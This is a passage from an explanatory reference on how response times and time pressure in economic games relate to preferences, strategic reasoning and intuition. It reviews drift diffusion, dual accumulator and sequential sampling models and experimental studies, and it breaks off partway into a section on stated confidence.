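where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Response time also includes a few things that are not part of the decision, such as reading the screen and pressing a key, and the model adds a constant for these. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so researchers usually set s to 1.

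The table compares four people, with v measured per second:

| | Threshold a | Drift v | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice, hasty person | 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 s |
| Unclear choice, careful person | 2 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 3.70 s |
| Clear choice, careful person | 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 3.05 s |
| Very clear choice, hasty person | 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |

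The first two people choose the better option equally often, but one takes four times as long as the other. Their choices depend only on the product of a and v, which is 0.5 for both. Their times also depend on the ratio a/v, which is 2 for the first person and 8 for the second. A researcher who knows the choice frequency and the mean decision time can therefore work out both a and v. For the first person, the choice frequency implies that av = 0.5. Since tanh(av) equals 2P − 1, or 0.462, the mean decision time of 0.92 implies that a/v = 0.92/0.462 = 2. The only positive solution is a = 1 and v = 0.5.

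The other rows show that slower responses can be either more or less accurate. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 with the drift at 0.5 makes the person slower and more accurate, while lowering the drift from 2 to 0.5 with the threshold at 1 makes the person slower and less accurate. Slow choices will therefore be more accurate than fast ones if people differ mainly in caution, and less accurate if decisions differ mainly in difficulty.

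In the basic model, if neither caution nor difficulty varies, a slow choice is just as likely to be correct as a quick choice in the same problem. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* notes for its version of the model that correct and incorrect choices differ in their response times only if the balance starts closer to one threshold than to the other.

To infer closeness from time, a researcher also has to assume that people don't lower their threshold when a decision is hard. With no drift, the mean decision time is 1 second when a = 1, the longest possible for that threshold, but a quarter of a second when a = 0.5. Lowering the threshold can be sensible, since more evidence doesn't help when there is nothing to detect. Goldfarb and colleagues studied people who judged the direction of moving dots and could attempt as many trials as they liked in a fixed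 period. The best strategy on impossible trials was to guess at once, and in the fitted drift diffusion model participants were least cautious on the hardest trials. A player who finds a game hopeless may also lower their threshold and choose quickly despite being indifferent.

### Inferring preferences from time

The evidence that people slow down near indifference is strongest for decisions that involve no opponent. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed choices between gambles and sure amounts, between money now and money later, and between ways of dividing money with a stranger. They used each person's choices to estimate a preference, such as patience, and calculated how close the person was to indifference in each decision. Response times peaked at indifference in all three kinds of decision.

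They then tried the reverse, inferring preferences from times. In one experiment, all 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that could win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people refused, and the refusals alone can't be used to rank them by loss aversion. But those who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses over the whole experiment, as expected if they were closer to accepting (rank correlation 0.43).

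Response times could even replace choices in estimating preferences. Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, found the preference that would make the person indifferent in each, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with estimates from choices at 0.44 to 0.71. A drift diffusion model fitted to all of the times did somewhat worse, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. One reason to focus on the slowest decisions is that noise can carry the balance to a threshold quickly even when the options are close, so a fast choice is weak evidence of how strong a preference is. A slow choice is much more informative because a strong drift rarely leaves the balance between the thresholds for long.

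People were also more likely to reverse their slow choices. When they faced the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. The relationship held after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the estimated difference in value between the options.

These decisions typically took one to three seconds, while those in the games described earlier took from about ten seconds to well over a minute. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that their results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, where a long time may reflect careful thought. Researchers might interpret the same long time as a sign that a person is well informed or that the person has no idea which option is better.

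### A gap that depends on beliefs

In a game, the gap between the options also depends on beliefs. In the first game in this reference, the gap was Δ = 2 − 3q for a player who expected the other player to choose A with probability q. If the drift is proportional to this gap, so that v = kΔ, the drift diffusion model gives the logit formula of quantal response, with λ = 2ak/s². The precision parameter λ then combines the player's caution, a, with their sensitivity to the payoff gap, k.

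How much response times can add depends on why λ differs between players. The three players who all chose A 73.1% of the time had λ = 2, 1 and 5, and saw gaps of 50 cents, a dollar and 20 cents. Suppose they differ only in caution, with k = 1 and thresholds of 1, 0.5 and 2.5. Their mean decision times are then 0.92, 0.23 and 5.78 seconds, so we can tell them apart by response time. If they instead share a threshold of 1 and differ only in sensitivity, all three have a drift of 0.5 and a mean decision time of 0.92 seconds, so we can't use response time to work out who held which belief.

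Applying the formula directly to a game also assumes that the player settles on a belief before comparing the actions. More plausibly, players form their beliefs while they deliberate, and their own inclinations affect what they expect the other player to do. Golman, Bhatia and Kane (2019) model this process in *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making*.

In the dual accumulator model, a player keeps one set of running totals for their own actions and another for the opponent's. All of the totals start at zero, and each round of deliberation has four parts:

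1. The player imagines the opponent taking one action. Actions with higher totals are more likely to come to mind.
2. The player adds to each of their own actions the payoff it would earn against the imagined one.
3. The player imagines taking one of their own actions, again more often one with a higher total.
4. The player adds to each of the opponent's actions the payoff it would earn the opponent against that choice.

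After a set number of rounds, the player picks the action with the highest total. One parameter determines how strongly the totals influence what comes to mind. If it is zero, every action is equally likely, and the player never takes the opponent's incentives into account.

The same game shows how beliefs and preferences affect each other. Suppose the player first imagines the opponent choosing A. The player would then earn nothing from A and $1 from B, and so leans towards B. If the parameter is 1 when payoffs are in dollars, the player imagines choosing B with probability 73.1%. If so, the opponent would earn $2 from A and nothing from B, so in the next round the player imagines the opponent choosing A with probability 88.1%. A first impression that the opponent will choose A therefore tends to strengthen itself.

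After one round, half the players choose A and half choose B, depending on which of the opponent's actions they imagined. After two rounds, 64% choose A. Everyone who first imagined the opponent playing B still chooses A, because the $2 they counted for A is more than the second round can add to B. Some of the others switch to A. The share of players who choose A therefore depends on how long they deliberate, even though the payoffs stay the same and everyone compares the totals correctly.

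Golman and colleagues tested the dual accumulator model on choices by 48 people who each played 12 three-by-three games without feedback. They fitted each model to 11 of a person's choices and predicted the twelfth. The dual accumulator model had an average squared error of 0.178, compared with 0.200 for level-k with random errors, 0.217 for quantal response equilibrium and 0.230 for noisy introspection. Giving each action a probability of one third would have scored 0.222, so the dual accumulator model improved on uniform guessing by about a fifth, while quantal response equilibrium barely improved on it and noisy introspection did worse. Eleven choices are few for estimating two parameters per person. Noisy introspection had the best fit before the test on held-out choices, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

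This model's predictions about time are less direct than those of the drift diffusion model. Each person uses the same number of rounds of deliberation in every game, so a close decision takes no longer than a clear one. The model instead predicts how choices change with deliberation. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty, so each player would like to claim slightly less than the other. In the model, undercutting takes rounds of deliberation, so claims should fall as people take longer. Golman and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Rubinstein in which people took longer to make the lowest claim than the highest, although the times for claims in between showed no clear pattern. Golman and colleagues also predict that time pressure makes choices noisier and less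 strategic.

The dual accumulator model, although an accumulation model, therefore predicts an effect in the same direction as the step-counting account. Golman and colleagues also estimated the number of rounds for each of the 48 people, from 1 to 48, but used only their choices. Comparing such estimates with the same people's response times would be a much harder test.

The model predicts that nobody will ever choose a dominated action, however little time they take, because such an action always has a lower total than the one that dominates it. This prediction is too strong, since some people do choose dominated actions, as in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's harder game. Golman and colleagues suggest that a small amount of noise in the final choice would fix this.

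### When to stop gathering evidence

In *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (2022), Duarte Gonçalves lets players decide how long to deliberate. A player is unsure how often the other players choose each action, and can learn about it by drawing observations of their behaviour one at a time. An observation might be a memory of what somebody did in a similar situation. Each observation takes effort, so the player stops when further sampling is no longer worth it, and takes the best action given what they have learned.

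Suppose a player in the same two-action game starts out considering every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their initial estimate of q is then one half, and the first observation is equally likely to be the other player's A or B. If it is a B, the estimate falls to one third, and A now looks better by a dollar. If it is an A, the estimate rises to two thirds, which makes the player exactly indifferent. Suppose also that each observation takes effort equivalent to losing 3 cents. A player who drew a B stops and chooses A, since it would take a long run of A's to change the decision. A player who drew an A continues, because the next observation will favour one action or the other. Both players started with the same belief and payoffs, but the one who found the options closer takes longer to choose.

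Gonçalves proves a general version of this for games with two actions and prior beliefs that follow a beta distribution, as they do in this example. The longer a player has been sampling, the smaller the advantage at which they are willing to stop, because one more observation hardly changes their estimate and is less likely to be worth taking. In drift diffusion terms, the two thresholds move towards each other over time, so players who stop late are closer to indifference on average. With fixed thresholds, the amount of evidence at the moment of choice is always the same.

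This is an equilibrium because the observations come from the players' actual behaviour, which results from everybody's sampling. That assumption is awkward for initial play, since someone meeting a game for the first time has never seen anyone play it. Gonçalves interprets the observations as memories of similar situations, and acknowledges that a stable environment is a strong assumption. The assumption is easier to defend for familiar kinds of interaction than for an abstract table of payoffs.

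The model also predicts how payoffs affect response times. In matching pennies, raising one player's payoff for an action should lead that player to choose it more often. The opponent should then choose the best response to that action more often and faster, and the other action less often and more slowly. Gonçalves tested this with Friedman and Ward's data on six versions of the game, played without feedback, and found that opponents' choices and response times both changed in the predicted direction.

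The participants had also reported what they expected the other player to do, which allowed a direct test of whether slower players were closer to indifference. Across 3,300 observations, doubling the response time went with a reported belief about two percentage points closer to indifference. This supports the prediction, but the effect is so small that response time is a poor guide to a particular player's belief. Gonçalves presents these results as suggestive and does not claim that the model fits better than competing models.

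Sequential sampling can also explain the main result of the step-counting literature. Higher stakes make each observation more valuable, so players sample for longer. Gonçalves proves that if the stakes are high enough, players choose only actions that survive a given number of rounds of strategic elimination. In the first round, a player rules out actions that are not a best response to any belief. In the second, they rule out actions that make sense only if the opponent plays an action ruled out in the first, and so on. Longer times and more sophisticated choices can therefore go together even if nobody reasons through a series of levels. The same model can predict that higher stakes make people slower and more sophisticated, and that among people facing the same stakes, the slower ones are closer to indifference.

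### Slow choices near a threshold

A good place to look for indifference in a game is the point where a player's choice changes as the payoffs improve. Schotter and Trevino (2020), in *Is response time predictive of choice?*, used a game in which two players each choose between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one that costs 18. The return on the risky action depends on an unknown number. If the number is at least 100, the risky action pays that number. If it is 0 or less, the risky action pays nothing. In between, it pays the number only if both players choose it. Each player sees a private signal close to the true number, so a sensible strategy is to take the risk whenever the signal is above some threshold.

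In the main experiment, 84 students played 50 rounds, and about 90% were using a threshold by the second half. Schotter and Trevino asked whether response times in the first half could predict those thresholds. They left out the first round and found the signal that each student had thought about longest. The median difference between this signal and the student's later threshold was 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference was also not significant for the second-slowest signal (−4.3), but it was for the third-slowest (11.1). The game's equilibrium threshold of 35.3 differed from the students' thresholds by a median of 13.9 points, so Schotter and Trevino conclude that response times predicted thresholds better than equilibrium did.

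This conclusion holds for the group but not for individuals. The differences between the slowest signals and the later thresholds had a standard deviation of 47 points, compared with 20 for the equilibrium prediction. The equilibrium was too high for most people, but the slowest signal could be far off in either direction. Schotter and Trevino reduced the spread to 27 points by using whichever of the two slowest signals was closer to the student's later threshold, but this requires already knowing the threshold. Thresholds estimated from choices in the first half had a median error of almost zero and a standard deviation of 20, so they are the better predictor overall.

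When Schotter and Trevino pooled everyone's data, response times fell as signals moved further from the threshold, as the drift diffusion model predicts. The evidence from individual students was mixed. About half of those who used thresholds (39 of 76) had earlier spent less time on a signal close to their eventual threshold than they later spent on one further away. Schotter and Trevino suggest that these students were still learning where their threshold should be. The students played with the same partner throughout and saw the result of every round, so their point of indifference could move, and a signal that later looked difficult might have seemed easy at first.

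Some of the extra time on signals near the usual thresholds may have gone into strategic reasoning, because those signals require a guess about what the partner will do. If a signal is far above 100 or far below 0, the best action is the same whatever the partner does. The relationship between response time and distance from the threshold fits the closeness account, but it does not rule out the step-counting one.

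*Response times in economic games*, a project on which Ian Krajbich collaborated, extends the evidence to four types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Response times depended on the difference in expected utility between the actions, and a drift diffusion model performed better than a model that treated choices and times as independent. This shows that the difference in expected utility affects both choices and times. The comparison is a fairly weak test, though, because choices and times are also related under the step-counting account.

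### Slower moves in chess

If slow choices mostly reflect difficulty, they should be worse than fast ones. Chess allows a direct check, because computer programs can judge the quality of a move far better than any human player. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often make from memory, and compared moves by the same player within the same game.

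Slower moves were less likely to be the best one. In classical chess, where players have at least two hours, each extra minute was associated with a drop of 1.8 percentage points in the chance of playing the program's best move. In rapid chess, which usually gives each player 10 to 60 minutes, the drop was 10.8 points per minute. In blitz chess, with 3 to 10 minutes for the game, it was about 0.9 points per second. The decline was close to a straight line from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so it did not come only from a few obvious moves that players made instantly.

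These figures are adjusted for how much time the player had left, how many positions the program had to examine, and how much better the best move was than the second-best. This last measure is close to the payoff gap in the models above, and players did take longer when it was small. But slow moves were worse even among positions with similar gaps. Sunde and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference comes from how difficult the player finds the position, which computer measures capture only in part. Slow moves were still worse when they repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate human players, which should come closer to what people find difficult.

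They conclude that the results contradict the standard drift diffusion model, which they say predicts better choices after longer deliberation when difficulty is held constant. Whether the model predicts this depends on why the times differ. If a player raises the threshold on some moves, those moves should be slower and better. If the threshold and the drift are both constant, the model predicts no relationship between time and quality. Slower moves should be worse in a version where the player is unsure how far apart the options are and the drift varies from move to move in ways the researcher cannot see. Easy moves are then quick and usually right, and the slow moves are mostly those where the evidence was weak.

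The chess results are less of a problem for step counting than they may appear. Sunde and colleagues point out that the trade-off between the effort and benefits of reasoning applies to problems of equal difficulty, and chess positions differ in how hard each step is. A player could take more steps in a difficult position, spend longer on each, and still miss the best move. The study is also observational, and its players are experts who rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns. It is strong evidence against the assumption that slower strategic choices are better, but it does not show how an inexperienced player uses the time in an unfamiliar game.

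### Where the two accounts disagree

Gonçalves observes that slower choices tend to be more sophisticated in games that players can solve by eliminating actions step by step, and closer to indifference in games with only two actions. Each account therefore has support mainly from the type of game that suits it. To test the two accounts against each other, an experimenter needs a game in which a choice that takes more steps of reasoning is also the clearer one.

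The following game, with payoffs in dollars as before, has this property.

| | Column picks L | Column picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Up** | 11, 2 | 1, 8 |
| **Row picks Down** | 2, 2 | 9, 8 |

The column player earns $8 from R and $2 from L, whatever the row player does. A level-1 row player does not consider this and treats L and R as equally likely. Up then earns $6 on average and Down earns $5.50, so this player picks Up, which is better by only 50 cents. A level-2 row player realises that the column player will pick R. Down then earns $9 and Up earns $1, so this player picks Down, which is better by $8.

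If each step adds time, people who pick Down should be slower than people who pick Up. This holds even if more valuable steps are faster, because a level-2 player has to complete the first step as well as the second. They should instead be faster if closeness determines time, because they see a much larger gap between the options. Gonçalves's model also implies that Down choices should be faster. Nearly all column players should pick R, so a row player's observations will mostly favour Down. If the player starts out considering every frequency of R equally likely, a single observation of R makes Down better by $2.33. The dual accumulator model, like step counting, predicts that Down choices should be slower. After one round, half of its players choose each action, and Down becomes more common in later rounds as players take the column player's incentives into account.

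A second version of the game would provide a check. If Up pays 17 against L and 4 against R, and Down pays 0.5 and 4.5, each level still chooses the same action, but the gap is 8 dollars for level 1 and 50 cents for level 2. Both accounts predict that Down will be slower in this version. If Down is faster in the first game and slower in the second, the size of the gap matters more than the number of steps. If Down is slower in both, the result favours step counting.

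That second result could also come from a player who first compares Up and Down as if L and R were equally likely, and only then notices what the column player will do. This player would be slow to choose Down in the first game, mostly because the gap in the first comparison is small. The experimenter could test for this by changing the 11 to a 14, which raises the level-1 gap from 50 cents to 2 dollars and leaves the level-2 gap at 8 dollars. If players then choose Down faster, closeness affects how long a step takes, even if the number of steps also matters.

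Quick guesses could also distort the comparison. People who guess will pick Up and Down about equally often, so they will make up a larger share of whichever action is less popular and make it look faster. Asking the row players what they expected the column player to do would help identify the guessers. It would also show whether those who picked Down expected R. Both accounts rely on this assumption when they assign that choice two steps or a gap of 8 dollars.

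## Why a fast choice is not proof of an intuitive one

Many researchers have used response times to decide whether a choice came from intuition or from deliberation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Intuition works faster than deliberation.
2. The people who chose A were faster than the people who chose B.
3. So A is the intuitive choice and B is the deliberate one.

It is fairly uncontroversial that intuitive choices tend to be fast, and researchers can measure how fast a choice was. But it does not follow that a fast choice was intuitive, because deliberation can be fast too. Suppose half of all choices in some game are intuitive, and nine in ten of those take less than 10 seconds. If only one in ten deliberate choices is that fast, then a choice made within 10 seconds is intuitive with probability 90%. If the decision is easy and seven in ten deliberate choices are that fast, the probability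 falls to 56%. A researcher cannot tell from response times alone which of these situations applies. Psychologists call an argument from a measurement back to the process behind it a reverse inference.

### The case for the inference

The largest body of evidence comes from a website that the economist Ariel Rubinstein helped to build for teachers of game theory. Students answered problems online before class, and the site recorded their response times without telling them. In 2007, Rubinstein, in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, reported the times of several thousand students and members of lecture audiences. None of them played for money. One of the games was this:

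| | Column picks L | Column picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks T** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player picks T a third of the time. Of the 2,029 students who played that role, 63% picked T. Their median response time was 37 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for those who picked B. Rubinstein considers T the instinctive choice because it can yield the largest payoff, while B requires some thought about what the opponent will want to avoid.

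The beauty contest provides better evidence that slow choices involve calculation. Among 2,423 people, the 4% who named exactly 22, the level-2 answer, took a median of 157 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for those who named 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25. Most people in the faster group had probably not worked out two thirds of two thirds of 50.

Rubinstein (2016), in *A Typology of Players*, extended the idea from choices to people. In each of ten games, an action counted as contemplative if the people who chose it took longer than the median for the whole game, and as instinctive if they took less. A player's contemplative index is the share of games in which they chose a contemplative action. Rubinstein also asked seventeen graduate students, who did not know the times, which actions seemed more instinctive. A clear majority agreed with the classification in seven games, and the students were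 about evenly split in the other three. In eight of the ten games, people with a higher index in the other games were more likely to choose the contemplative action, but the correlations were only about 0.05 to 0.15.

So people who tend to choose the fast actions probably differ in some stable way from people who tend to choose the slow ones, but the difference need not be in intuition. In the game above, T is the level-1 choice and B is the level-2 choice, so step counting also predicts that B will be slower, as does closeness. Suppose players' beliefs about the chance of L are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then two thirds of them will prefer T, by an average of 1 point, and the rest will prefer B, by an average of only half a point. The players who pick T will be faster because their choice is clearer, even if everyone deliberates in the same way.

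Rubinstein did not treat every fast choice as instinctive. In the traveler's dilemma, lecture audiences took 72 seconds to claim the maximum of $300 and 70 seconds to claim an amount from $181 to $294. Rubinstein attributes the first choice to instinct and the second to picking a number more or less at random. The times are almost the same, so the distinction rests on a judgement about why people choose each amount.

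### Changing the payoffs changes which choice is fast

If people choose more slowly the closer they are to indifference, an experimenter can make either the selfish or the generous choice look intuitive by changing the payoffs. When most people clearly prefer the selfish option, most selfish choices are easy and therefore fast. The few generous choices come largely from people who are nearly indifferent, so they are slow. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*.

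In the first experiment, 41 people each made 216 decisions between $25 now and a larger amount later. They took the $25 in 53% of decisions, and the two choices took about equally long (1.17 and 1.23 seconds). Krajbich and colleagues then kept only the 140 decisions in which the immediate $25 should look attractive to a typical person. People took the $25 in 68% of these, and did so significantly faster than they chose to wait (1.15 against 1.26 seconds). A researcher who had run only those 140 decisions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

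In the second demonstration, 25 people each made 70 decisions about dividing money with someone else. They chose the selfish option 64% of the time, taking 2.8 seconds to choose it and 3.1 seconds to choose the generous one. The time difference was larger for more selfish people and close to zero for people who chose each option about half the time. It disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each person preferred the chosen option. But they estimated these preferences from the same choices, so they could have partly counted an intuitive pull towards selfishness as a preference.

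The third demonstration does not have this problem, because the experimenters changed the payoffs directly. In a public-goods game, each of four players decides how much of an endowment to contribute. Each unit contributed pays something to every player, including the contributor. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak used a version that paid each player 0.5 of a unit, found that faster people contributed more, and interpreted this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 students play that version and two others. Across the three versions, contributing a unit cost the contributor a net 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1 of a unit.

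| Return to each member | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 25% | 47% | 63% |
| Contribution of the faster half | 14% | 43% | 70% |
| Contribution of the slower half | 38% | 53% | 58% |

The faster half contributed significantly less than the slower half when the return was 0.3 and significantly more when it was 0.9. The difference at 0.5 was not significant. By the reverse inference, selfishness is intuitive when the return is 0.3 and cooperation is intuitive when it is 0.9.

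The faster half responded more to the payoffs than the slower half. Their contributions rose by 56 percentage points from the lowest return to the highest, compared with 20 points for the slower half. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of cooperating, though, as Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out a general leaning towards cooperation. In theories that contrast intuition with deliberation, intuition usually ignores details such as payoffs, although a defender could reply that it adapts to them.

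In a published reply, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that researchers should not label a response intuitive just because it was fast. But they argue that not all dual-process theories, which divide thinking into an automatic and a deliberate kind, rely on such labels, so the criticism does not apply to all of them. In the version they favour, a problem can bring two answers to mind automatically, and people start to deliberate when they notice that the answers conflict.

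The main example from Pennycook and colleagues is a puzzle about probabilities. People are told there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, then read a description that makes him sound like a doctor. Most go with the description, but in an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic they took about 5 seconds longer than when the numbers and the description agreed. A closeness model can also explain this delay, but Pennycook and colleagues think a further result is harder to explain with that model. Making the numbers less extreme, such as 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5, reduced the delay for people who followed the description but did not change the times of people who followed the numbers. They suggest that people who follow the numbers spend most of their time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions, while some of those who follow the description never notice the conflict.

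This use of response times is more careful because it compares people who gave the same answer to different problems. It does not support the original inference, which compares people who gave different answers to the same problem. The puzzles also have no opponent, so the same explanation has not yet been shown to work for games.

### Conflict and mistakes

One of the researchers behind the 2012 result later offered a different explanation. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argue that people are slow when they feel torn between helping themselves and helping others. In their first three studies, intermediate decisions took longer than extremely selfish or extremely cooperative ones. If response times rise and then fall as people become more cooperative, a straight line fitted to the data will tend to slope upwards when most participants are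 on the selfish side of the peak and downwards when most are on the cooperative side. This would explain why earlier studies found both upward and downward slopes.

The pattern does not always hold. In a game on Rubinstein's website, 8,531 people divided 10 tokens between themselves and a group fund. Those who contributed exactly 5 had the shortest median time, 94 seconds, compared with 108 for those who contributed nothing and 130 for those who contributed everything. Half is an obvious amount to choose without much thought, so some people may have picked it to avoid deciding between themselves and the group.

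The relationship between response time and generosity can also differ between people. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, asked 652 participants to choose among three ways of dividing 96 points between four people. Among participants who said they often try to see things from other people's point of view, slower choices were slightly less generous. Among those who said they seldom do, slower choices were more generous, but the relationship was not statistically significant. An average over all participants could therefore hide both patterns.

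Fast choosers may also seem more generous because they make more mistakes. In an ordinary public-goods game, a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, so any accidental contribution looks generous. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed two games that separate mistakes from generosity. Players in groups of four each had $10 and could contribute any whole number of dollars. Whatever the others did, a player earned the most by contributing $3 in the Low game and $7 in the High game, while the group earned the most if everyone gave $9. Giving less than $3 in the Low game or $7 in the High game reduced everyone's earnings, including the player's own, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a reason to do it.

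Suppose people who choose quickly pick amounts at random, and so give $5 on average, while slower people find the amount that pays them most. The quick people will look generous in the Low game and selfish in the High game. The results from 160 students fit this pattern. Each extra minute of response time was associated with a contribution $1.14 lower in the Low game and $0.96 higher in the High game. Faster students also made more contributions that hurt everyone. Among students who chose neither $3 nor $7, Recalde and colleagues could not distinguish the contributions in the two games, although an amount such as $5 helps the group in one and harms it in the other.

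Strength of preference could explain some reversals between games with different payoffs, but not why anyone would choose an amount that is worse for everybody. The results of Recalde and colleagues fit with *Response time and decision making* (Rubinstein, 2013), which found that short response times go with clear mistakes in individual decisions. They also seem to contradict the results of Krajbich and colleagues, whose fast participants responded strongly to the payoffs. The difference may come from how well the participants understood the games. Krajbich and colleagues used a simple payoff rule and left out 29 of their 204 students for failing questions about it, while Recalde and colleagues used a payoff table that was harder to read. But Recalde and colleagues found the same reversal in a simpler version of their game, so the table cannot be the whole explanation.

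### Making people hurry

When people choose their own pace, the fast ones may differ from the slow ones in understanding, preferences or effort. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some participants a short deadline. The experiment then measures the effect of having less time, rather than what kind of people choose quickly. That effect is also useful to know in itself because time is often short outside the laboratory, as Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) point out in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*.

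A deadline still does not isolate intuition. In the drift diffusion model, a hurried person may lower the threshold and decide on less of the same evidence. If the deadline is tight enough, the person may guess. Recalde and colleagues repeated their experiment with a time limit for some students and a compulsory wait for others. The hurried students again responded little to the change of game and made more mistakes, so more generous contributions under time pressure need not reflect generous instincts. Rand and colleagues had reported that time pressure increased contributions in ordinary public-goods games, but later studies largely failed to replicate this result.

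Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k Reasoning and Time Pressure in the 11-20 Money Request Game*, tested the effect of a deadline on strategic reasoning. Their participants knew beforehand that they would choose a number and might earn a bonus. They learned the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus only when the clock started. One group of 80 students then had three minutes to read this and choose, and another group of 80 had 15 seconds. These are the choices of everyone who answered in time:

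| Amount requested | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17–19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | 14% | 6% | 5% | 68% | 8% |
| Fifteen seconds | 22% | 20% | 5% | 46% | 8% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 5% |

The two groups differed significantly. Requests of 15 or less, which correspond to at least five steps of reasoning, came from 42% of the hurried students and 20% of the others. People are unlikely to take more steps when they have less time, so many of these choices probably did not come from step-by-step reasoning.

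Lindner and Sutter report that the hurried choices did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium, but say that this may be a coincidence. It almost certainly is, because players following the equilibrium would never choose a number from 11 to 14, and 14 of the 65 hurried students did. Such players would also choose 15 and 16 equally often, but 13 students chose 15 and only three chose 16. Random play explains the results better, but not completely. Lindner and Sutter could reject the hypothesis that everyone had guessed, but not a mixture in which half the students guessed and half followed the equilibrium (p = 0.15). Guesses spread evenly over the numbers would not make 15 so much more popular than its neighbours. Perhaps some students chose it because it was a round number near the middle of the range.

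An experimenter needs to know what hurried players look at to find out whether they are reasoning differently or only guessing. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang (2018) had participants play 29 three-by-three games under different time limits, using software that recorded which payoffs each player uncovered. With less time, more participants behaved like level-1 players or aimed for the outcome that was best for both players together, and fewer used complex rules such as Nash equilibrium. They were also more likely to ignore the other player's payoffs altogether.

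Guessing would not explain such a selective change in attention. It would also usually reduce earnings, and Spiliopoulos and colleagues found no significant loss. Their participants seem to have switched to simpler rules that still worked reasonably well. A simpler rule is not necessarily intuitive. A level-1 player in a three-by-three game still has to calculate and compare the average payoffs of three actions, although this is quicker than working out what the opponent will do.

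### What the clock records

All of these comparisons assume that the recorded time is mostly time spent deciding. Rubinstein's website measured the time from when the server received the request for a problem to when it received the answer, so the times include reading the problem and any delay in the connection. Rubinstein acknowledges this and advises against running such studies with fewer than several thousand people.

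A large sample removes the effect of these delays only if they are unrelated to the choice. Suppose everyone in the zero-sum game thinks for 20 seconds, but half skim the instructions in 10 seconds and half read them carefully in 30. If 80% of the skimmers and 50% of the careful readers pick T, the average time will be about 38 seconds for T and 44 for B. This gap comes entirely from reading time, and testing more people would only measure it more precisely. Putting the general rules on an earlier screen, as Krajbich and colleagues did in the public-goods game, helps reduce the problem. Even there, the recorded time included the time spent typing a number and clicking a button.

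Online participants can also get distracted. If 20 people take 40 seconds each, but one of them also leaves the computer for 10 minutes before answering, the average rises to 70 seconds while the median stays at 40. Medians and log transformation reduce the effect of a few long breaks, but researchers can't use them to identify a participant who spent 15 of their 40 seconds reading a message.

Deadlines leave the slowest people's choices out of the data. In Lindner and Sutter's experiment, 15 of the 80 hurried students did not answer in time. If all 15 had chosen a number from 17 to 19, the share of such choices would have been 56% instead of 46%. That is still below the 68% in the group with three minutes, but it would roughly halve the apparent effect of the deadline. Some programs fill such gaps automatically. In Krajbich and colleagues' experiment on dividing money, the computer chose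 the fair option for anyone who took more than 10 seconds. This happened only three times, and the researchers excluded those cases, which would otherwise have been recorded as slow generous choices that nobody made.

The interpretation of a delay also changes if the other player can see it. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied The Mind, a cooperative game in which two players hold numbered cards and have to play them in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. Suppose a partner with a 10 would still be waiting after five seconds one time in ten, and a partner with a 40 would still be waiting nine times in ten. If both cards were equally likely at the start, five seconds of silence makes the 40 nine times as likely as the 10. The choices of 150 people, each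 paired with a computer program, were closer to what this kind of inference predicts than to a rule of waiting a fixed time for each number on the card.

In The Mind, both players benefit when a delay is informative. But in bargaining, a buyer who accepts a price immediately may reveal that they would have paid more, so a buyer who knows the seller is watching has a reason to wait. The response time is then partly a strategic choice, and it could be long even if the buyer decided at once. Experimenters who want to use response time to measure thinking should therefore hide each player's delay from the other and tell both players that it is hidden.

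## What stated confidence in a game choice measures

A player who reports 60% confidence in a choice may be unsure about the opponent, about their own arithmetic or about something else, and each kind of doubt means something different in a model of strategic play. So although asking players how sure they are looks more direct than using response times to infer how they arrived at a choice, researchers still have to infer what the players are unsure about.

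### Four reasons for a low rating

In a stag hunt, both players do best by coordinating on the riskier action. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, used this version, with payoffs in euros:

| | Other player picks L | Other player picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick L** | 20, 20 | 15, 5 |
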